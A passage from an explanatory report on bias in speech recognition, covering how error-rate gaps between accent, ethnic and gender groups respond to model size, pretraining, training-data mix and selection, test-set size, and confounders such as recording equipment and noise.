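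The 16 systems also came from teams with different aims. Meta built MMS to cover more than a thousand languages, and Carnegie Mellon built OWSM to reproduce Whisper with public data. A later release date doesn't always mean more English training data, so the comparison can't show what extra hours would do for any one system. Facebook's four Casual Conversations models are more informative, because the relative gaps barely changed when the training data increased from 14,000 hours of video to over two million.

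### Three sizes of Whisper

Ginjala and colleagues compared three Whisper models, with 244 million, 764 million and 1.5 billion parameters. As the models got larger, the ratio of the highest error rate to the lowest fell for ethnic groups in Fair-Speech but rose for accents in Common Voice.

| Groups | Whisper model | Highest WER | Lowest WER | Absolute gap (points) | Ratio | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
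| Ethnic groups | Small | 18.6% (Black) | 4.6% (Asian) | 14.0 | 4.04 | 304% |
| Ethnic groups | Medium | 12.4% (Black) | 3.8% (Asian) | 8.6 | 3.28 | 228% |
| Ethnic groups | Large-v3 | 10.2% (Black) | 3.3% (Asian) | 7.0 | 3.13 | 213% |
| Accents | Small | 20.3% (African) | 6.3% (Canadian) | 14.0 | 3.23 | 223% |
| Accents | Medium | 13.2% (Indian) | 4.2% (Canadian) | 9.0 | 3.15 | 215% |
| Accents | Large-v3 | 19.0% (Indian) | 3.6% (Canadian) | 15.4 | 5.34 | 434% |

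The accent gap widened because large-v3 inserted far more words for Indian speakers, equal to 9.6% of the words spoken, up from 1.5% with the medium model. Substitution errors for the same speakers fell from 10.0% to 8.3%. If large-v3 had matched the medium model's insertion rate, its WER for Indian speakers would have been about 11%. African speakers would then have had the highest WER, at 13.0%, and the ratio would have been about 3.7, still slightly above the smaller models' ratios.

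The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because OpenAI trained large-v3 on a much larger collection than the other two, and an earlier Whisper model had transcribed most of it. Other model families show no common pattern either. Both ratios were lower for the larger Qwen3 model, but the larger Granite model had a lower ratio for ethnic groups and a higher one for accents.

### Pretraining on untranscribed speech

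Transcribed speech is expensive, so many developers first train an encoder on audio alone, for example by having it predict hidden stretches of sound. This self-supervised pretraining could help groups with few transcripts. *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (Chang, Chou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such pretraining narrows the error gap between African American English (AAE) and Mainstream American English (MAE).

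One study froze four pretrained encoders and trained a recogniser on top of each with 100 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks. A fifth recogniser had no pretrained encoder. The test used 922 clips from interviews with AAE speakers and 922 from interviews with young white MAE speakers, matched on speaker age and gender, and clip length.

| Encoder | WER, AAE | WER, MAE | Absolute gap (points) | Relative gap |
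|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8% | 65.3% | 9.5 | 15% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 52.8% | 37.2% | 15.6 | 42% |
| XLS-R | 52.7% | 39.0% | 13.7 | 35% |
| HuBERT | 43.7% | 29.8% | 13.9 | 47% |
| WavLM | 28.1% | 21.3% | 6.8 | 32% |

Every encoder greatly lowered both error rates but widened the relative gap, and all except WavLM also widened the absolute gap. On average, pretraining removed 41% of the errors on AAE and 51% on MAE. The relative gap grew partly because both error rates started very high, which had kept it small.

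The amount of pretraining audio mattered less than its content. XLS-R learned from about 437,000 hours in many languages and wav2vec 2.0 from roughly 1,000 hours of English audiobooks, yet their error rates on AAE were almost identical. WavLM's audio included podcasts and YouTube videos, which Chang and colleagues think may have contained some AAE. The encoders also differ in design, so the results can't be attributed to the data alone. The MAE speakers were recorded in a soundproof booth, while the AAE recordings had lower audio quality, which could account for some of the gap in every row.

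### Diminishing returns from extra hours

*WorldSpeech* (2026) fine-tuned a fast version of Whisper large-v3 on increasing amounts of speech in eleven languages. Error rates fell throughout, most steeply over the first 200 hours and only slowly after 500. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025) reports that, in 13 African languages, Whisper improved most over the first 50 hours. With more data, it kept improving in Swahili, but its performance levelled off or fluctuated in some other languages.

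*Towards Robust Speech Recognition for Jamaican Patois Music Transcription* (2025) describes such curves with a power law:

WER = A × M^(−α) × D^(−β)

M is the number of model parameters, D is the hours of training data, and A, α and β are constants fitted to the results. A larger β means extra hours help more.

Returns diminish quickly for Bambara, a West African language. In the African experiments, fine-tuning MMS on one hour of Bambara gave an error rate of 72.2%, and 20 hours gave 19.0%. A power law through those two points has a β of about 0.45, which means halving the error rate takes 4.7 times as many hours. The last two rows below extend that curve.

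| Hours of Bambara | Error rate | Extra hours | Points removed | Points per extra hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.2% | – | – | – |
| 20 | 19.0% | 19 | 53.2 | 2.8 |
| 95 (projected) | 9.5% | 75 | 9.5 | 0.13 |
| 450 (projected) | 4.8% | 355 | 4.7 | 0.01 |

Real curves often flatten sooner than this.

The power law also helps explain why relative gaps persist. Suppose two groups followed the same curve, but the better-served group supplied ten times as many hours of recordings. The worse-served group's error rate would be about 2.8 (10^0.45) times as high. Doubling both groups' hours would lower both rates but leave that ratio unchanged. Doubling only the worse-served group's hours would cut the ratio to about 2.1, and closing the gap would require equal hours. In practice, each group also learns from other groups' recordings, and some groups' speech sounds vary more, so equal hours need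 not produce equal error rates.

Most published curves follow whole languages, not speaker groups within one. *Accented Speech Recognition* (2022) came closer to testing groups by mixing about 45 hours of accented English into the fine-tuning data of wav2vec 2.0. The WER on accented speech fell from 28.8% to 20.4%, while the WER on a control set of short spoken queries did not change. The absolute and relative gaps between the two test sets therefore narrowed, though the sets differed in more than accent. In the Dutch experiment, pooled training widened the relative gap because the better-served children gained even more.

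Adding other speakers' recordings may even reduce the benefit. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which recognisers trained only on AAE did 18.6% better than those trained on both AAE and MAE.

Fine-tuning on very little data may not significantly reduce errors. *Whisper-Based Speech Transcription from Videos Across Multiple Languages for Cross-Cultural Understanding* (2026) describes fine-tuning Whisper on ten hours or less in each of seven languages. The first attempt made Whisper worse. A better one lowered the WER from 29.7% to 26.0%, but the improvement was not significant. Hebrew had far less speech in Whisper's original training data than the other six languages, yet Whisper transcribed it about as well, so the amount of training data alone doesn't determine a group's error rate.

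Transcript accuracy matters too. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) reports that 785 hours of Swiss German television with good subtitles worked as well as 1,367 hours with subtitles of mixed quality. Dialect films with clean subtitles lowered the WER by 2.28 points, while inaccurately subtitled series from the same streaming service raised it by 2.92 points.

### More speakers or more minutes from each?

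In *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of training hours, speaker count and accent diversity more carefully than any other study discussed here. They fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter MMS model on speakers who mostly shared one accent, then measured the CER on accents absent from the training data. The English model, for example, was trained on American readers and tested on people whose first languages included Hindi, Korean and Arabic.

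In the comparison below, the total training time is the same across each row, so more speakers means fewer minutes from each.

| Training speakers | Test speakers | Total minutes | CER, 5 speakers | CER, 10 speakers | CER, 15 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | Non-native English | 300 | 17.3% | 15.9% | 15.7% |
| Mexican | Spanish, from Spain | 300 | 7.8% | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| From Anhui, China | Mandarin, other regions | 150 | 60.3% | 51.6% | 39.9% |

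Adding speakers lowered the error rate in all three languages. In English, the first five extra speakers lowered it by 1.4 points and the next five by only 0.2. In Mandarin, where the error rate was still very high, the second five helped more than the first.

The researchers also trained English models on up to 40 hours of speech from a single American. As the hours increased, the error rate kept falling for other Americans, whose accents were similar to the speaker's, but stayed at around 20% for non-native speakers, so both the absolute and the relative gap must have grown.

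Adding accents did little to reduce errors. When Yong and colleagues replaced up to four of the 20 American speakers with speakers who had other accents, such as Irish or New Zealand ones, the error rate on non-native accents fell slightly at first and then rose again. The Spanish results were similar, and there was no benefit in Mandarin. But four speakers add little variety, and none of them had the accents used in the test. The results cast doubt on whether a few extra accents prepare a recogniser for unfamiliar ones, but they don't justify leaving out the group that developers want to serve.

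As in the experiment on impaired speech, new speakers gain less than those in the training data. *Mići Princ* (2026) describes fine-tuning Whisper on an audiobook in Chakavian, a Croatian dialect. WER fell by 63% for two readers well represented in training, but by only 45% and 40% for two absent from it. These figures are rough because there were only two readers of each kind, but they fit the view that fine-tuning for a dialect needs recordings of many speakers.

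### Changing the share of women

Gender is the easiest trait to vary, because large collections contain plenty of speech from both women and men. *Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance* (Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier, 2019) found that women supplied less speech than men in French radio and television recordings and had higher error rates. Women who were practised broadcasters with enough recordings were an exception, so the amount of data was not the only possible cause.

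The same team then ran a controlled experiment on LibriSpeech, described in *Investigating the Impact of Gender Representation in ASR Training Data* (Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier, 2021). They trained recognisers from scratch on 3,816 audiobook readings, with women recording 30%, 50% or 70% of them. They also trained one recogniser only on women's readings and one only on men's, using 2,671 readings for each.

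| Share recorded by women | WER, women | WER, men | Absolute gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.7% | 9.1% | 5.6 | 61% |
| 30% | 10.9% | 8.3% | 2.6 | 31% |
| 50% | 11.0% | 9.1% | 1.9 | 21% |
| 70% | 9.6% | 8.3% | 1.3 | 16% |
| 100% | 10.9% | 12.7% | 1.8 (men higher) | 17% (men higher) |

Leaving women out of the training data did serious harm, and raising their share from 30% to 70% halved both gaps without making the recogniser less accurate for men. The difference between women and men was statistically significant at 30% but not at 50% or 70%. That doesn't prove the difference had disappeared, and the recogniser was still more accurate for men at both 50% and 70%.

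The choice of individual readers also had a large effect. Two more training sets, each half women and half men but with different readers, gave overall error rates of 9.3% and 7.7%, a larger difference than any between the 30%, 50% and 70% sets. This is direct evidence that variety within a group matters, although nobody measured what made one selection of readers better. The gender gap varied less, at 2.1 points (25%) in the first set and 1.5 points (22%) in the second. The fall in the relative gap from 31% to 16% is therefore probably not due only to the choice of readers, but the test set had only 40 speakers.

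Fine-tuning a pretrained model gave a less orderly result. In *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Whisper small on eleven LibriSpeech mixes, ranging from only men to only women. The original model's WER was 11.7% for women and 9.1% for men, so women's was 2.6 points (29%) higher. Fine-tuning only on men's speech gave the smallest gap, under 0.1 points (1%). Fine-tuning only on women's speech gave a WER of 7.6% for women and 9.5% for men, so men's was 1.9 points (25%) higher.

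Women's WER fell by 3.2 points after fine-tuning on men alone and by 4.1 points after fine-tuning on women alone, so most of the improvement did not depend on adding women's voices. Whisper's original training data already included many women, so fine-tuning may have helped more by adapting the model to audiobooks than by exposing it to more women's speech.

ElGhazaly and colleagues recommend a mix with 60 to 70% women, but the results are too erratic to support an ideal share. Overall WER rose from 7.6% to 9.9% when the share of women went from 70% to 80%, an increase nearly as large as the original gender gap. The increase probably came from chance differences between training runs or among the test set's 33 speakers, rather than from such a small change in the mix.

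The gender mix also matters in self-supervised pretraining. *Don't speak too fast* (2021) found that a balanced mix generally worked best, but that adding a small amount of speech from the missing gender recovered most of the lost performance. A group that is almost absent from the training data therefore stands to gain most from the first few hours of added speech.

### Choosing which recordings to transcribe

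If each extra hour helps less than the last, developers can save money by choosing recordings well. In Google's experiment, 3 million Southern queries narrowed the gap more than 5.5 million big-city queries.

Kothawade, Mekala and colleagues (2021), in *DITTO*, automated the choice for a developer who can afford to transcribe only about 20 minutes of speech. The developer supplies 20 untranscribed clips of the target accent. The program summarises the sound of each clip as 39 numbers and compares the target clips with a large pool of other recordings. It then builds up a selection that maximises this score:

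score = sum over target clips of their similarity to the closest selected clip + sum over selected clips of their similarity to the closest target clip

The first sum rewards a selection that covers the variety in the target clips, and the second penalises irrelevant recordings. People transcribe the selected clips, and the developer fine-tunes the recogniser on them. The researchers repeated this for each accent in two collections, producing a separate model each time.

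| Collection | Training clips | Highest WER | Lowest WER | Absolute gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian accents | None | 53.1% | 11.1% | 42.0 | 378% |
| Indian accents | Random | 44.8% | 9.7% | 35.1 | 362% |
| Indian accents | Selected by DITTO | 39.9% | 9.2% | 30.7 | 334% |
| Non-native accents | None | 37.0% | 18.1% | 18.9 | 104% |
| Non-native accents | Random | 33.7% | 17.1% | 16.6 | 97% |
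| Non-native accents | Selected by DITTO | 31.6% | 15.4% | 16.2 | 105% |

DITTO beat random selection for every accent, mainly because nearly all the clips it chose had the target accent, compared with about 7 to 20% of randomly selected clips. The absolute gaps shrank, but one relative gap narrowed only modestly and the other hardly changed, because the best-served accent also got targeted data.

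The gains for Indian accents are probably overstated. That collection has only one speaker per accent, and the same voice was used for training and testing, so the program may have been matching voices rather than accents. The non-native collection, with four speakers per accent, is a fairer test, and the advantage over random selection was smaller there.

Developers can also choose which sentences a speaker reads. *Error-driven Fixed-Budget ASR Personalization for Accented Speakers* (2021) describes a program trained to predict which sentences a recogniser will get wrong for a particular person. In one case, 14 minutes of those sentences lowered the WER by 6 points, while randomly chosen sentences took 22 minutes to do the same. This saves the speaker effort, but the method is designed to adapt a recogniser to one person, not a whole group.

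### How large does a test set need to be?

A test set has to be large enough to show whether any of these changes worked. The Artie Bias Corpus is for testing, so its size limits how precisely anyone can measure the result. Meyer and colleagues, who created it, note that a real bias could exist and go undetected. Ngueajio and Washington warn that the corpus may be too small for any significant reduction of bias, but the size of a test set doesn't limit what training can achieve.

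If the corpus's 264 Indian and 558 US clips were independent, the standard error of the gap between the two accents (its typical chance variation) would be:

standard error = s × √(1/264 + 1/558)

Here s is the standard deviation of the error rate across clips. The p-value that Meyer and colleagues published for the original recogniser implies an s of about 21 points, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points. The 95% margin of error is roughly twice that, so the gap was 19.0 points, give or take 3.1. The relative gap of 88% could have been anywhere from about 70% to 109%.

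The true margins are probably wider, because clips from one speaker tend to have similar error rates. If each speaker supplies m clips, and r is the correlation between the error rates of one speaker's clips, the squared standard error grows by this factor:

1 + (m − 1) × r

If every speaker supplied five clips and r were 0.3, the factor would be 2.2, and the 264 Indian clips would provide only as much information as 120 independent ones. The margin on the absolute gap would widen from 3.1 to 4.6 points, and the range for the relative gap would widen to 62–119%. A 19-point gap would still be clear, but a 3-point gap would be too small to detect.

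The number of speakers matters even when the number of clips is fixed. In the simulations by Liu and colleagues, spreading each group's 5,000 clips over 500 speakers instead of 100 cut the rate of false differences from 42.6% to 14.9%. Their remedy is a statistical model that gives each speaker an adjustment of their own:

log(expected errors) = log(words spoken) + group effect + speaker effect

With this model, false differences appeared in about 5% of runs, as they should. It also gave much wider intervals for LibriSpeech's gender gaps. The 95% interval for the ratio of men's error rate to women's grew from 0.76–0.97 to 0.67–1.14 on one test set, and from 1.23–1.46 to 0.93–1.76 on the harder one, which ElGhazaly and colleagues later used for their gender mixes. The harder set has 33 speakers, and its results are consistent with men's error rate being anywhere from 7% lower than women's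 to 76% higher.

Veliche and colleagues used the same model to analyse Fair-Speech, and Rai, Rahangdale and colleagues (2025), in *ASR-FAIRBENCH*, built a public ranking of recognisers on Fair-Speech. It is simpler to use one clip per person. *VIBE* (2026) did this with 406 second-language speakers in a test of bias in audio language models. Larger test sets are also appearing, such as the new Indian English and Hindi sets that Bezzam, Banga and colleagues describe in *The Open ASR Leaderboard Adds Its First Global South Language*. These have 4,888 speakers between them and are on a leaderboard that many developers already use to compare recognisers.

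## How much of the gap comes from recording conditions and other spurious correlations?

Recording conditions can account for a sizeable part of the error gap in some datasets and for little of it in others. They probably inflated the differences in error rates between towns in the interviews that Koenecke and colleagues used in 2020, because interviewers used tape recorders in some places and digital equipment in others. In Fair-Speech, where participants recorded themselves on mobile devices, Black speakers still have the highest error rates after researchers control for background noise, age, gender and income, though not for echo or distortion.

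### A worked case

Suppose a recogniser has a WER of 10% for group A on a good microphone and 20% on a cheap one. Group B's speech is slightly harder to recognise, so its rates are 13% and 23%. A fifth of group A's recordings come from cheap microphones, compared with four fifths of group B's.

| Recordings | WER, group A | WER, group B | Absolute gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
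| Good microphone | 10% | 13% | 3.0 | 30% |
| Cheap microphone | 20% | 23% | 3.0 | 15% |
| All | 12% | 21% | 9.0 | 75% |
| All, after fine-tuning | 10.4% | 14.6% | 4.2 | 40% |

The third row shows the harm to measurement. The measured gap is 9 points, but 6 of them come from the microphones, so attributing the whole gap to group B's accent overstates the accent's effect by a factor of three.

The last row illustrates the harm to training. A developer fine-tunes the recogniser on group B's recordings, and it learns to handle cheap microphones, which now add 2 points to the error rate instead of 10. It learns nothing about group B's speech, so the error rate for a group B speaker with a good microphone stays at 13%. Because the measured gap falls by more than half, the developer may still conclude that the recogniser has learned the accent.

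The 21% is a valid figure for describing the service people receive, since some groups may have worse equipment. Herron and colleagues point out that noisy recordings can be useful in a test set for this reason. Researchers need to separate out the effect of equipment only when they want to find the cause of a gap or choose a remedy.

Lin and colleagues warn that recordings of marginalised groups come disproportionately from echoing rooms and cheap hardware, and that models may use those conditions as a stand-in for the group. In their clearest example, programs that detect vocal fold paralysis relied on differences in length and loudness between patients' recordings and healthy people's. A speech recogniser is less likely to learn such a shortcut because its task is to predict words, not identify speakers. It is more likely to adapt to the equipment, as in the table.

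### How much does audio quality matter?

A 10-point penalty for poor audio is realistic. *Voice of India* (2026), a test of recognisers on everyday Indian speech, sorted recordings into quarters by automatically rated sound quality. From the best quarter to the worst, the WER of ElevenLabs' Scribe rose from 15.31% to 25.20%, and that of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 13.42% to 23.44%. Both rose by about 10 points, a relative increase of 65% for Scribe and 75% for Gemini. Differences between women and men in the same test were only about 3 to 4%.

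People with poor recordings may also differ in other ways, so the cleaner test is to degrade the same recordings artificially. In their comparison of nine recognisers, Ginjala and colleagues added echo to every Fair-Speech recording. The echo took a second to die away, but the overall WER rose only from 7.8% to 8.4% for Whisper large-v3 and from 4.7% to 5.0% for Qwen3-ASR 1.7B. Noise as loud as the speech raised the rates more, to 12.1% and 7.4%.

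Noise doesn't always affect groups equally, however. On Common Voice, the same team added noise to both groups' recordings at a tenth of the power of the speech. Qwen3's WER rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian speakers but fell from 4.6% to 3.9% for Canadian speakers. The gap therefore grew from 3.2 to 7.4 points, or from 70% to 190% of the Canadian rate. Poor audio can magnify a difference that comes from speech, and when it does, the gap can't be divided neatly into a speech part and an equipment part.

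When the researchers inserted a pause equal to a quarter of each recording's length, Whisper small's WER for African accents rose to 4.2 times its previous level, and the ratio between the worst- and best-served accents rose from 3.2 to 15.0. This result is not robust, because the African group had only about 50 clips and the effect almost disappeared with longer pauses. It still suggests that errors caused by a habit as minor as waiting before speaking could be mistaken for an effect of accent.

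### The claim about the Artie Bias Corpus

In an often-repeated point about the Artie Bias Corpus, Meyer and colleagues wrote that regional differences in hardware and internet connections might produce noise that correlates with particular groups. They called this hard to disentangle and possibly worth investigating, but did not measure noise in the corpus. They looked for a link between gender and accent, the two traits they studied, and found no evidence of one.

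Two years later, Ngueajio and Washington wrote in their literature review that "the corpus contains spurious correlated signals". They stated an earlier possibility as fact without citing any new measurement. The absence of a link between gender and accent doesn't refute the claim either, since it is unrelated to microphones.

In Artie's fine-tuning results, most of the narrowing of the gap between Indian and US speakers came from the pooled stage, which Meyer and colleagues designed partly to adapt the model to Common Voice's noise. If the Indian clips were noisier than the US ones, this adaptation alone would have narrowed the gap.

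### Tape recorders in the African American English interviews

*Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) takes the common precaution of comparing groups only within each dataset, because differences between datasets may affect errors more than speakers' traits do. This precaution is not enough for CORAAL, a collection of interviews with African Americans that is one of the paper's four datasets.

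CORAAL has grown over many years, and different teams recorded its interviews in different ways. In *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) examined the 2021 release, which has seven sets of interviews from six places. Two sets were recorded on magnetic tape, and a third was recorded digitally but without a separate microphone for the interviewee. The researchers ran Whisper large-v2 on the full interviews, including the interviewers' speech.

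They also measured how unusual the language in each set was. They trained a small language model on the transcripts from each of the seven sets and calculated its perplexity when predicting each character in the other six. A perplexity of 7 means that prediction was as hard as guessing among seven equally likely characters. For each set, the last column below averages the perplexities of the six models trained on the other sets.

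| Interviews | Recording | Speakers | WER | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rochester, New York | Digital | 15 | 13.67% | 7.5 |
| Valdosta, Georgia | Digital | 12 | 19.09% | 9.1 |
| Washington, DC, second set | Digital | 48 | 19.78% | 8.2 |
| Atlanta, Georgia | Digital | 13 | 21.05% | 8.5 |
| Washington, DC, first set | Tape | 68 | 22.12% | 8.1 |
| Lower East Side, New York | Digital, no interviewee microphone | 10 | 26.55% | 7.0 |
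| Princeville, North Carolina | Tape | 16 | 33.16% | 10.7 |

The three sets with poorer equipment have the three highest error rates. They average 27.3%, which is 8.9 points (48%) higher than the 18.4% average for the other four. Equipment fits the definition of a confounder that Li and colleagues use, because it affects the error rate, varies with the places where different dialects predominate, and is not part of the dialect.

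Princeville can't show how much the equipment matters, because it was recorded on tape and also has the least predictable language. The Lower East Side set has the most predictable transcripts but the second-highest WER, while Valdosta has the second least predictable language but the second-lowest WER. Both cases point to equipment rather than vocabulary and grammar as the explanation, although perplexity, the measure of predictability, is calculated from transcripts and can't detect differences in pronunciation. The two Washington sets suggest a smaller effect. Their speakers came from the same city, and the set recorded on tape had a WER only 2.3 points, or 12%, higher.

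Li and colleagues then tested Whisper on Princeville speech recorded with professional equipment, using interviews with Black residents from *This Side of the River*, a documentary about the town. On short clips of the interviewees alone, Whisper's WER was 56% for the CORAAL recordings from Princeville and 25 to 27% for the two Georgia sets. On 316 utterances from the film, it was 29.31%, which is 27 points lower than on the Princeville tapes and close to the Georgia figures. This would mean that equipment causes about nine tenths of Princeville's disadvantage relative to Georgia.

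That estimate is probably too high. The speakers in the film are different people who knew they were on camera, and film editors tend to keep the clearest speech. The film is also on YouTube, and OpenAI trained Whisper on audio from the internet, so the training data may include it. Li and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and call for more experiments on speaking style as well as recording quality.

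### What fine-tuning did with those recordings

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Whisper on half of the CORAAL clips. On test clips from the same interviews, the average WER fell from 34.35% to 27.15%, a relative reduction of 21%. WER remained considerably higher on the three poorly recorded sets than on the rest. On the documentary, the fine-tuned model's WER was 82.07%, nearly three times the original Whisper's.

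The 53-point jump is unlikely to have come from the model learning tape hiss and then failing on clean audio, as in the worked case. Only about a third of the training clips came from tape, so the model had plenty of digital audio to learn from. Li and colleagues also froze the encoder and trained only the decoder, so the model's processing of the sound stayed the same. The jump looks more like the decoder started repeating or dropping phrases, as Whisper sometimes does, but they did not break the errors down by type. The result is a reason for caution about the fine-tuned model, but only weak evidence about the effect of microphones.

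### Controlling for noise in Fair-Speech

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Fair-Speech. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies how error gaps change when developers shrink a recogniser to fit on a phone. Citing Li and colleagues, it also checks whether noisy recordings could explain the gaps between ethnic groups.

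They estimated the signal-to-noise ratio of every recording, which compares the power of the speech with that of the background:

signal-to-noise ratio = 10 × log₁₀(speech power / noise power)

The signal-to-noise ratio is measured in decibels (dB). At 20 dB the speech has a hundred times the power of the noise, at 10 dB it has ten times, and at 0 dB they are equal. The researchers fitted a straight line that predicts a recording's WER from this ratio, subtracted the prediction from the actual WER, and tested whether the remainder still differed by ethnic group.

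They did, in all 34 combinations of model and compression method. The ratio between the highest and lowest groups' error rates was also larger after the adjustment in every case, by 15.0% on average (range 4.7% to 32.3%), so noise had apparently made the disparity look slightly smaller than it was.

The average adjustment of 15% could come from a small change in error rates. For Whisper large-v3 without compression, Black speakers had a WER of 9.78% and Asian speakers 3.27%, a gap of 6.5 points or 199%. A 15% adjustment would raise the ratio of the two rates from 2.99 to 3.44, and the relative gap to 244%. A fall of 0.4 points in the Asian speakers' rate would have the same effect. Ginjala and colleagues report the adjustment only for the ratio, so its effect on the absolute gap is unknown.

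The 34 results are also not fully independent. They all come from one set of recordings and one family of models, so they amount to one test repeated on similar models. The test also treats recordings from the same person as independent, the same flaw as in Artie's. Still, noise seems unlikely to be the main cause of the gap, because the gap does not shrink when researchers adjust for noise.

The control's simple noise estimate may miss echo, which is made of the speaker's own voice, and distortion, which changes the speech itself, as when a microphone overloads or a codec discards detail. The control also fits a straight line between signal-to-noise ratio and errors, although a drop from 30 to 20 dB may have almost no effect while a drop from 10 to 0 dB raises errors substantially. Reviewers suggested an additional check using software that predicts how listeners would rate a recording,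 but the researchers had not run it by publication.

The gaps in coverage also help reconcile the two datasets. CORAAL's problems were old tape and a missing microphone, which would cause the distortion and distant, echoing speech that a noise control misses. Fair-Speech participants recorded themselves on mobile devices, not tape, so Herron and colleagues go too far in listing it among datasets recorded in the same conditions for everyone. Phones and rooms could differ, though not by as much as a 1960s tape machine and a modern digital recorder might.

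### Age, gender, income and first language

Speaker traits can be confounded with each other as well as with equipment. Herron and colleagues give the example of a test set in which 1 in 20 men but only 1 in 100 women have Parkinson's disease, which makes speech harder to recognise. The recogniser would make more errors on the men's speech, and a researcher who didn't know about the disease would attribute the difference to gender.

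Fair-Speech shows large differences on every trait its speakers reported. The figures below, from Veliche and colleagues, are for Whisper large-v2.

| Trait | Highest WER | Lowest WER | Absolute gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 9.52% (Black) | 3.70% (Asian) | 5.8 | 157% |
| Gender | 7.91% (men) | 3.86% (women) | 4.1 | 105% |
| Age | 7.48% (31–45) | 3.65% (46–65) | 3.8 | 105% |
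| Income | 6.38% (middle) | 3.62% (highest) | 2.8 | 76% |
| First language | 6.11% (English) | 3.78% (other) | 2.3 | 62% |

Some of these differences are implausible. Voices change little in middle age, so there is no obvious reason for the error rate to be twice as high for people of 40 as for people of 50. Recognisers also do better here with non-native speakers than with native speakers, while most studies find the opposite.

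When Herron and colleagues matched speakers on every other trait, the differences by income, age and gender disappeared, but Black speakers' disadvantage remained. Before matching, they had removed recordings below 10 dB and extreme outliers, including some people whose average WER was over 100%.

The researchers couldn't match speakers across first languages because first language overlaps too closely with ethnicity. All the native Mandarin speakers are Asian, and nearly all the native Spanish speakers are Hispanic. They instead compared ethnic groups among native English speakers only. Black native speakers had the highest error rates with every recogniser, and they account for the apparent disadvantage of native speakers as a whole.

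Ginjala and colleagues independently reached the same explanation. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 8.2% for native English speakers and 3.8% for native Mandarin speakers, a gap of 4.4 points (116% relative). They attribute the gap to the large proportion of Black and Native American speakers in the native English group.

The conclusion that gender has no broad effect is less secure. Men supplied many more of the Black speakers' recordings than women did, so ethnicity explains some of the gender gap. But even if men had supplied all of those recordings, and men and women of the same ethnicity had equal error rates, the gap would be only 3.6 points (a WER of 7.6% for men and 4.0% for women), by a rough calculation from the published figures for Whisper large-v2. The actual gap was 4.1 points, although the recordings were divided much less unevenly than that. Men in at least one ethnic group must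 therefore have had a higher error rate than women, unless another trait or a few outliers account for the difference. Koenecke and colleagues found a higher error rate for men among Black speakers in 2020. An average over many small matched sets can easily miss a difference confined to one group, and Herron and colleagues note that the results varied widely from set to set.

### Separating causes with a regression

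Matching discards speakers who have no counterpart, but a regression can keep them all by estimating the effects of all the factors at once. The model that Liu and colleagues proposed to handle differences between speakers can also include other recorded factors as additional terms.

They used simulated data to show why it is needed. Two groups had the same underlying error rate and 5,000 ten-word recordings each. A nuisance factor, which could represent a noisy line, raised errors by about 11% and affected 90% of one group's recordings but 10% of the other's. In a simple comparison, the first group's error rate was 8.4% higher on average (roughly 5.5% against 5.1%), and the difference was statistically significant in 83.3% of the simulations. When the regression included the nuisance factor, the difference was significant in 5.1% of the simulations, about the proportion expected by chance.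 A weak confounder can therefore create a small but statistically significant gap in a large dataset. The correction works only if someone has recorded the factor.

Veliche and colleagues wrote that the model accounted for confounding factors when they applied it to Fair-Speech, but as they describe it, each regression included only the trait of interest and an adjustment for each speaker. The speaker adjustment doesn't remove the influence of ethnicity from the gender gap, so their estimate that men's error rate was 39% higher than women's (95% interval 26% to 53%) is not evidence against the matched comparison.

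The regression also gives a much larger gap than the raw figures. It puts Black speakers' error rate about 96% above white speakers', but the same recogniser's raw WER was 4.90% for Black speakers and 4.03% for white speakers, a relative gap of 22%. Veliche and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. A few white speakers with very high error rates could produce it, because they would raise the group's overall WER much more than the typical white speaker's rate.

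### What people say and how they say it

Fair-Speech participants worded their own commands, so some groups' commands might have been harder to recognise than others'. Herron and colleagues measured the proportion of words missing from a standard English dictionary and found that it varied little between groups. The groups with the most errors did not always have the highest proportion of these words.

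Recording length could matter more. In *Voice of India*, Amazon's recogniser had a WER of 18.74% on recordings shorter than two seconds, 79% higher than the 10.45% on those longer than five seconds, because short recordings give it less context. A group that gave shorter commands would therefore seem harder to understand. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a numerical summary of each sentence's content to the regression. Any group effect that remains is probably caused by the sound of the recordings.

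Errors in the reference transcripts could also account for some of the gap. Meta's linguists checked 200 random Fair-Speech transcripts and found an error rate of 1.47%, which is small compared with most of the WERs above but more than half of Qwen3's 2.79% for white speakers. Veliche and colleagues don't break the error rate down by group. If transcribers made more mistakes with Black speakers, the measured gap would be too wide.

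The regression should leave out factors that are part of how a group speaks, such as rhythm. Lai and Holliday (2023), in *Exploring Sources of Racial Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, had speakers of African American English and General American English do a reading task, which keeps the words the same. They confirmed the racial gap in error rates and examined its relationship with seven measures of speech rhythm. Adjusting for rhythm might make the gap disappear from the results, but the researcher would then have found the gap's cause, not shown that the gap was spurious.

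### How bad would the recordings have to be?

A simple bound helps to judge what equipment can explain. Suppose two groups' speech is equally easy to recognise, and poor audio multiplies the error rate by k. If it affects a proportion p of one group's recordings and q of the other's, the ratio between their error rates is:

ratio = (1 + p(k − 1)) / (1 + q(k − 1))

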